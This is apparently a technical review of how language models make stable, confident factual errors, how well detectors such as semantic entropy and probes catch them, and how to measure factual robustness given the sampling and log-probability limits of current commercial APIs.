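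Guesses of this kind should be unstable, since a calibrated model with no information spreads its probability over many dates. DeepSeek-V3 behaved this way when researchers asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can't lower the score. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. With a target of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.

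Right-or-wrong scoring also favours making the same guess every time. If three answers have a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of being right, a model that samples them in those proportions is right 34.5% of the time, while one that always gives the first is right 40% of the time. Training on such a score would therefore turn varying guesses into a stable one, even if the training text contained no falsehoods.

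### More near-certain errors after post-training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, a set that includes many obscure subjects. They used greedy decoding and counted wrong answers whose average token probability (a geometric mean) was at least 0.95. The last two columns are calculated from their counts:

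| Model | Near-certain errors: base | Near-certain errors: tuned | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong: base | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

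When the team drew ten more answers to each of these questions at a temperature of 0.7, the tuned models repeated the identical wrong answer every time in 68.4% of cases. The errors were most common on moderately to very obscure subjects. The training text seems unlikely to have repeated a falsehood about such subjects often, so post-training looks like a second cause of stable errors.

The size of the increase is less certain. Tuned models are more likely to answer in full sentences, whose easily predicted words raise the average. Given the same prompts as the base models, without the chat template, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors. But with its template, Qwen3-8B made 35 times as many as its base model in one comparison and 10 times as many in the other.

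Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on tuned ones. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average of 0.790 on chat models with unselected questions, so 0.51 can't be typical of tuned models. It may apply only to near-certain errors, which are the ones Huang's team resampled.

The team traced the overconfidence to the last 15% of the network's layers, where the wrong answer's lead grew from almost nothing to more than 4 logits. Limiting the lead that direct preference optimisation could create reduced near-certain errors in Mistral-7B by up to 35.3%. Five remedies applied after training, including a majority vote over samples, removed at most about 8% of these errors.

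### Self-consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 samples, drawn from a fixed prompt at temperature 0.5 without truncation, all mean the same thing. An answer can pass this test without being close to certain. If there is only one rival answer, an answer with a probability of 0.82 at temperature 1 passes about half the time.

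Across the nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on trivia and school science, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. So as models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors are self-consistent ones, which resampling misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) predicts the same trend, but because newer models more often decline to answer when they are unsure.

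Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on four models. They compared correct answers with self-consistent errors and, separately, with inconsistent ones. The ranges below cover all four models and both question sets:

| Detector | AUROC: self-consistent errors | AUROC: inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
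| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

The failure of semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition. If every error in the test has zero entropy, a correct answer can at best tie with an error. If a share *s* of the correct answers also has zero entropy, the AUROC is *s*/2, which cannot exceed 0.5. The few scores above 0.5 are possible because the detector drew its own samples. The drops for P(True) and the probes are more informative because neither method uses agreement between samples.

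Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) examine this circularity in *The Detectability Gap*. They drew three answers per question and separated errors in which at least two answers agreed from errors in which all three differed. With disagreement as the measure, AUROC differed between the two groups by 0.35 to 0.46. This difference shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 with measures of how much the full responses varied, though these measures still depend on the same three samples.

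A stricter test, possible for two diffusion models, used only information from a single answer. These models fill in an answer over many steps rather than from left to right. The difference was between 0.04 and 0.16 and was statistically significant on four of the six combinations of model and question set. Repeated errors are therefore somewhat harder to detect even without comparing samples, but much of the main reported difference comes from how researchers define the groups.

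Stable errors also vary between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. If widely repeated falsehoods were the main cause, models trained on similar web text should share more of these errors. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open. The low overlap explains why a second model helps. The largest gains came from larger models, especially one from a different family.

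### Confidently wrong about a known fact

Some stable errors concern facts that the model can state correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then put a harmless preamble before each one, such as a child asking for help with a school project. They checked how confident the model was in the answers that became wrong. Between 10% and 40% of these errors passed the threshold for high certainty.

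The follow-up, *HACK*, used more natural preambles and found that 9% to 43% of the resulting errors on known facts were confident. These preambles caused errors on only 4% to 11% of known facts, so multiplying the ranges puts confident errors at between about 0.3% and 5% of them. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B gave the national animal of Greenland as "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", although the correct answer, the polar bear, was among its known facts.

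"High certainty" is too strong a term here, because the threshold is the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones, and for one Mistral model it was a first-token probability of 0.5. The instruction-tuned version's errors were more worrying, since about a fifth of them were at 0.9 or above. The larger of two Gemma models was at least as confident in its errors as the smaller. The prompts also differed in the number of example questions, with three in the first test and one in the second, so the preamble may not explain every change.

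The correct fact seems to remain in the model. *HACK* shifted the model's hidden states in a direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on facts the model had never answered correctly.

### Facts that sampling does not reach

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much knowledge a model has beyond what its outputs show. They pair correct answers with incorrect ones and define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output (token probability or P(True), for example) or from a probe trained on its hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than any output score does.

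The question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" shows the difference. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma-2-9B scored six possible answers as follows:

| Answer | Token probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.028 |
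| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs. Token probability ranks three of them correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly.

The study covered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the best output score did. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

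For each question, the researchers also drew 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. When they added the correct answer to the list by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer on 9% of all questions, or 7.2% by a stricter count. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would be missing from 1,000 samples only 5% of the time, so most of these correct answers must be less likely than that.

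The probe is unlikely to be recognising only answers that are typical of the model, because its correct training examples were greedy answers and its wrong ones were high-temperature samples. A probe that favoured typical answers would have given a low score to an answer the model never gives. But a perfect ranking is weaker evidence when there are few wrong answers, since random scores would put the right answer first among five candidates a fifth of the time.

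Hidden knowledge is hard to use. Picking the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the samples wherever it was missing would have raised it to 32.0%.

Frontier models similarly fail to recall some facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* counts a fact as stored if the model can supply it in its original Wikipedia context, and as known only if the model usually answers four questions about it correctly, two of them reversed. A model might complete a passage about Oasis with the name of the club where the band first played, but fail when asked which band first played there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% without written reasoning. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models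 could not recall directly. Some of these failures come from the direction of the question rather than unstable sampling, so the figures measure access to knowledge in general, not only stability.

### Latent knowledge and later learning

A correct answer that appears only occasionally can still be informative. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the official identifiers of medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. They drew 50 answers per term at a temperature of 1 and credited the model with latent knowledge of a term if at least one answer was correct. They then trained the model on 800 terms for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and tested it with greedy decoding after each epoch.

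The model began with 2.8% of the identifiers correct and had learned 71.9% by the end. It learned 98.4% of the terms with latent knowledge, in an average of 2.9 epochs, and 69.7% of the others, in an average of 11.4. These percentages imply that only about 60 of the 800 terms had latent knowledge. Latent knowledge still multiplied the rate of learning by about 2.7 after adjustment for how often terms and identifiers appear in the medical literature. If a model has a 2% chance of giving the correct answer in each sample, fifty samples will miss it more than a third of the time, so the terms classed as lacking latent knowledge probably included some that the model partly knew.

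Latent knowledge also predicted which facts the model would learn without being trained on them. In a second experiment, the researchers excluded 379 gene terms from training, all of which the model had got wrong. After training on other gene terms, the model answered 22 of the excluded terms correctly at some point, and latent knowledge multiplied the rate by 13.7 (95% interval 4.4 to 42.6).

Latent knowledge did not predict forgetting. The model lost 24 of the 43 gene terms it had known at the start, and the estimated effect of latent knowledge was close to none (a ratio of 0.86). But the interval, 0.16 to 4.65, is too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction.

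"Known" means different things in these studies. If a probe can identify an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples, that answer counts as hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out* but would not count as latent knowledge in the medical study.

### Which signal separates which cases

Sampling can place a question in one of four groups only if someone already knows the right answer:

| | The samples agree | The samples differ |
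|---|---|---|
| **The right answer appears** | Who was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012? Marcelo Viana, 30 times out of 30 | What is the target of Sotorasib? KRAS G12C in some samples and G12D in others |
| **The right answer does not appear** | What sport does Masahito Noto play? Baseball, three times out of three (he plays football) | Who composed *The Mission*? "Various", James Horner and The Doors (it was Ennio Morricone) |

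The Noto and *Mission* questions come from Darshan and colleagues. The other two appeared earlier, in the work of Xu and colleagues and of Farquhar and colleagues.

Agreement among samples distinguishes stable answers from unstable ones, but it can't show whether a stable answer is correct, as with Viana and baseball. Log-probability does little better, and *Rethinking Hallucinations* found that such scores follow consistency more reliably than correctness. A probe or a second model helps somewhat, but a probe learns from answers that someone has already marked as correct or incorrect, so it also depends on an outside source of truth. For confident errors of this kind, *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) recommends comparing the answer with external evidence as the most direct check.

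When the samples differ, a system can safely decline to answer without further checks. To give an answer, it must determine which candidate, if any, is right. A probe, or reasoning before the answer, may help in the Sotorasib example. In the example of *The Mission*, choosing among the three samples cannot work because all of them are wrong.

### Stability among answers known to be correct

Measuring stability is still useful when the correct answers are known. A hospital with a verified list of drug doses could use a stability score to find the doses that a model gets right under greedy decoding but often gets wrong when sampled. Such a score, including the Factual Robustness Score, measures how dependably the model reproduces the correct answers, and stable falsehoods cannot distort it as long as the reference answers are correct. But a high score on the listed questions gives no assurance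 that a stable answer to a new question is correct.

Restricting the score to correct answers also includes lucky guesses, which post-training may have made stable, and excludes facts that the model stores but doesn't give as its greedy answer. Excluding those facts matters because Fastowski and colleagues suggest, among other uses, choosing facts for further training by their low scores. In the medical study, only 22 of the 800 terms would have passed their filter. The filter would have discarded the terms with latent knowledge that greedy decoding got wrong, although models learn such terms quickly in training.

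## How can robustness be measured on current models?

Computing the Factual Robustness Score requires changing the temperature and seeing the probabilities of about ten candidate tokens. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't allow this on their leading models. The score can still be computed for open-weight models, but tests of the strongest commercial models have to rely mainly on repeated answers.

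### What the companies' interfaces allow

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities unless reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer the "none" setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, temperature can range from 0 to 2, and a request can return up to 20 candidate tokens per position. Twenty candidates are enough to calculate the ten-candidate entropy in the Factual Robustness Score.

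Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and its list of baseline settings has no option for token probabilities. Developers can't switch off reasoning on these models or on Claude Opus 5.5. In Anthropic's tests, asking Fable 5.2 to answer directly didn't stop it from reasoning at medium effort or above. Reasoning tokens count towards the limit on response length, so the five-token cap that Fastowski and colleagues used could end a response before any answer appeared.

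Google stopped supporting temperature, top-p and top-k in July 2026. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore these settings. Google says the change applies to all later Gemini models, and that future generations will return an error instead of ignoring the settings. Google's *Gemini 3 デベロッパー ガイド* (its developer guide, in Japanese) had already advised developers to leave temperature at 1.0, because Gemini 3's reasoning was optimised for that value.

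A silently ignored setting is worse for a tester than an error. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores temperature, so a full temperature sweep would run normally but produce all ten batches of answers at the same setting. Every fact would then seem as robust at a temperature of 2.0 as at 0.2.

Gemini's token probabilities were available only briefly. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Google's cloud platform in July 2025. About a year later, J_Kvt's forum post *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reported that they still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on newer models. A reply confirmed that the lack of support was intended for all 3.X models. In September 2026, Google restricted the 2.5 models to developers who had already been using them.

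| Models | Temperature | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | With reasoning off | Up to 20 per position, with reasoning off |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | No option listed |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored | No |
| Open-weight models, such as Gemma 4 31B | Any value | Whole vocabulary |

Testers should send a trial request to check that a model returns token probabilities before relying on them. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user found that GPT-5.1 returned them although OpenAI had not announced the feature. A request that set the number of top candidates without also asking for probabilities succeeded but returned none.

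### What a tester can compute

With full logits, a tester can compute the probability of any chosen answer at any temperature and under any truncation rule, without drawing samples.

Twenty log-probabilities are enough for part of this calculation. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so the tester can recalculate the distribution among the 20 at a new temperature:

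$$p_T(i) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_{j \in \text{top 20}} p_j^{1/T}}$$

This exactly matches the behaviour of a system with top-k set to 20, but it can be far from that of an untruncated system. For the toy answer with nine rivals and a long tail, it gives Bohr a probability of 50% at a temperature of 2.0, while the true figure without truncation is 2%. A breaking temperature found this way should therefore be labelled "top-k 20".

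The formula also assumes that the interface reports probabilities from before it applied temperature. The tester can check this by comparing the probabilities reported for the same token at two temperatures. The interface returns probabilities only for the text the model wrote, so the tester can't look up the probability of another correct wording.

A tester who receives only text can still measure self-consistency, the discrete form of semantic entropy and the share of correct answers, but only at the company's own settings, and so cannot find a breaking temperature. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* suggests using the level of reasoning to control how predictable the output is, but this is a poor substitute for temperature because more reasoning changes how the model reaches its answer.

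Reasoning effort still has to be the same throughout a test. Anthropic sets it to high by default on Fable 5.2 and to medium on Opus 5.5, so a comparison that doesn't specify it would run Fable 5.2 at the higher setting.

### Models that reason before answering

When a model reasons first, it samples a long chain of text and then an answer that depends on the chain. The probability of answer *a* to question *x* is an average over all the chains *r* that the model might have written:

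$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

The token probabilities of the final answer give only the last factor, for the one chain the model wrote. Suppose that 60% of chains conclude that the answer to the atom question is Bohr and 40% conclude that it is Rutherford, and that each chain then gives its own conclusion a probability of 0.99 and the other name 0.01. In any one response the model looks 99% sure, but over all chains it answers Bohr only 59.8% of the time.

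The entropy of the final token is 0.056 (natural logarithms), while the entropy of the answers over all chains is 0.674. Token entropy therefore misses more than nine-tenths of the uncertainty in this example, because the reasoning in each chain settles the answer before the final token.

The remedy is to sample complete responses, each with its own reasoning, and count the answers. With an open-weight model, the tester can instead average the final answer's probability over several chains of reasoning. This is slightly more precise than counting, but it reduces the variance by only about 4% when the reasoning in each chain largely determines the answer, as it does here.

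Open-weight models that can run with reasoning on or off are worth testing both ways. The results without reasoning show direct recall, and those with reasoning show how the system people use behaves. With reasoning on, however, a temperature sweep also tests whether the model can write hundreds of coherent tokens at high temperature, which has little to do with the fact being tested.

### Why answers vary at temperature 0

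Greedy decoding may give different answers to the same question, although it should always give the same one. Computers round numbers after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps affects the result. If a computer keeps four digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001.

Graphics processors compute a model's logits from very long sums, which they split into parts. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the split can depend on how many requests the processors are handling at once, so other people's requests can slightly change the logits for an identical prompt.

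Google and OpenAI do not promise identical results when a prompt is repeated. Google's *Content generation parameters* describes output at temperature 0 as mostly deterministic, with slight variation possible. OpenAI has deprecated its seed setting, which never guaranteed repeatable output.

A small change matters only if the two leading tokens are nearly tied. In bfloat16, a number format commonly used to run models, values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If a correct token leads its only rival by 0.125, its probability at temperature 1 is 53%. So if rounding can reverse an answer, sampling would already show that the answer is unstable. Reversing the toy answer, which has a lead of 4.4, would take a change 35 times as large as the 0.125 step.

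Rounding has many more chances to change the output when the reasoning is long. If one token in a thousand were so close to a tie that rounding changed which token was chosen, two runs of a 2,000-token chain would stay identical only 14% of the time. Many of the chains that diverged would still reach the same answer, but a tester can't assume that they will.

Where greedy decoding is available, a tester can measure this variation by running every question five times and recording how often the answer changes. If 2% of answers change when the question is repeated word for word, a 3% change after paraphrasing is very little evidence that the wording matters. Testers who run the model on their own hardware can remove most of the variation by processing one request at a time on the same machine with the same software.

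### Choosing the facts and settings

A fair comparison uses facts that every model answers correctly, which may be hard to find. Five models that each answer 60% of 2,000 questions correctly would share 1,200 correct answers if they all got the same questions right, but only about 160 if their results were independent. The real number should lie in between, and the tester should report it because the shared set will over-represent famous facts.

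Selecting facts from one sampled answer lets in lucky guesses. A fact that the model gets right 30% of the time has a 30% chance of being selected. Requiring at least three correct answers out of five lowers that chance to 16%, while a fact that the model gets right 90% of the time still has a 99% chance. The tester should then score the selected facts on new answers, because the first five overstate the model's accuracy on any fact that passed by luck.

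The same five answers to every question, including those that don't qualify, give each model's accuracy, which has to appear alongside any robustness score.

Sampling settings need to be identical across models wherever the interface allows. On open-weight models, that means setting top-k and top-p explicitly instead of accepting each model's defaults. With full logits, the tester can list the accepted wordings of each answer and add up their probabilities at each temperature. Each wording should include the token that ends the answer. Otherwise the probability of "Bohr" would include that of "Bohr's student", a different answer.

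### How many answers to draw

Ten samples are too few to show whether an answer near the limit is right at least half the time. An answer with a true rate of 0.6 should pass this test, but it fails 17% of the time:

| Answers drawn | Fails at a true rate of 0.6 | Fails at a true rate of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 5% |
| 20 | 13% | 2% |
| 50 | 6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2% | Under 0.1% |

Most answers are further from the limit. An answer with a true rate of 0.9 is almost never correct fewer than five times out of ten. A tester can therefore draw ten answers and continue to 50 only when three to seven are correct, as long as they fix this rule in advance.

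Reporting the rate of correct answers avoids the arbitrary cutoff of one half, but ten correct answers out of ten are still compatible with a true rate as low as 74% (a one-sided 95% confidence limit), and 30 out of 30 with one as low as 90%.

For comparing models rather than judging single facts, adding questions helps more than adding answers per question. Suppose the true rates average 0.8, with a variance of 0.06 across questions. With 10,000 answers in total, the standard error of the model's average is 0.8 percentage points for 1,000 questions with ten answers each, and 1.8 points for 200 questions with 50 answers each.

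### Marking the answers

Each answer should count as correct, wrong, or unusable, which includes refusals and incoherent text. Grouping the wrong answers by meaning is also useful, because a fact for which the model keeps giving the same wrong answer calls for a different remedy from one for which its wrong answers vary widely.

Marking errors can look like fragility. If the marking rejects 10% of correct answers, a true rate of 0.55 appears as just under 0.5, and the test records the answer as broken. The error rate can also differ between models, which forced Cacioli to withdraw a headline result.

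Human judges should therefore check a sample from each model and each condition, since high temperatures and reworded questions produce more unusual phrasing. With 200 correct answers per model, an estimated rejection rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

### Answers that never break

When an answer still passes at the highest temperature tested, the tester knows only that its breaking temperature is higher. Statisticians call such a value censored. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they don't invent a date of death. The FRS gives every unbroken answer a perfect score, which is similar to inventing such a date.

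The simplest alternative is to report the share of answers that still pass at each temperature. If a single number is necessary, the tester can average the breaking temperatures, using the highest temperature tested for answers that don't break. Suppose that 30% of answers break at 1.4, 20% break at 1.8 and the other half still pass at 2.0, the highest temperature tested. The average is 0.3 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.78. This average doesn't measure robustness above 2.0, but it compares models fairly as long as they are all tested up to the same limit.

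### Adding paraphrases and a challenge

On a model that allows greedy decoding, one answer to each of ten checked paraphrases is enough to show the effect of wording. Without greedy decoding, an answer could change because of either wording or chance. To separate the two, the tester draws two answers to each paraphrase and compares how often answers to the same wording agree with how often answers to different wordings agree.

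Suppose a model answers Bohr 95% of the time for eight of the wordings and 20% of the time for the other two, and answers Rutherford the rest of the time. Two answers to the same wording agree 86% of the time, while two answers to different wordings agree 66% of the time. The 20-point difference is the effect of wording. Estimates for one question are noisy, so it is best to average the difference over many questions.

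For the challenge, the tester can put one false sentence before each question and draw five answers. The tester should first run a short trial to find a kind of false sentence that changes some answers but not nearly all. For questions the model originally got wrong, the tester should use a true sentence instead, to test whether the model accepts a correction.

The challenge can also come after the model's first answer. The request then ends with the user's turn, so this method can be used with Claude Fable 5.2 and recent Gemini models, which reject requests that end with a partly written reply for the model to continue.

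### What it costs

| Part of the test | Answers per question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and accuracy | 5 | Text |
| Repeated answers to a fixed prompt | 20 | Text |
| Two answers to each of ten paraphrases | 20 | Text |
| One false or true sentence | 5 | Text |
| Full FRS temperature sweep | 100 | Temperature |
| FRS with binary search | Up to 40 | Temperature |
| Probability curve for a fixed answer | None (one pass per accepted wording) | Full logits |

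The four parts that need only text use 50 answers per selected fact, half as many as the FRS sweep alone, but they don't measure the breaking temperature. On an open-weight model without reasoning, the probability curve replaces the sweep and takes almost no compute.

Grouping answers by meaning requires a second model, usually a much smaller one. If this model compares each new answer in both directions with one member of every existing group, ten answers require 18 comparisons when they all mean the same thing and 90 when they all differ. For short answers, merging identical strings first removes most of these comparisons.

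Reasoning can cost far more than the answers. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. If each question takes 100 input tokens and each response takes 300 output tokens including reasoning, 50 answers per fact cost $0.64, and a test of 500 facts costs $320. At 2,000 output tokens per response, the test costs about $2,020. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token.

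The number of requests also depends on the company. OpenAI allows up to 128 answers per request and charges for the tokens in all of them. Google rejects the equivalent setting on Gemini 3.7 Flash, so each answer from that model needs its own request.
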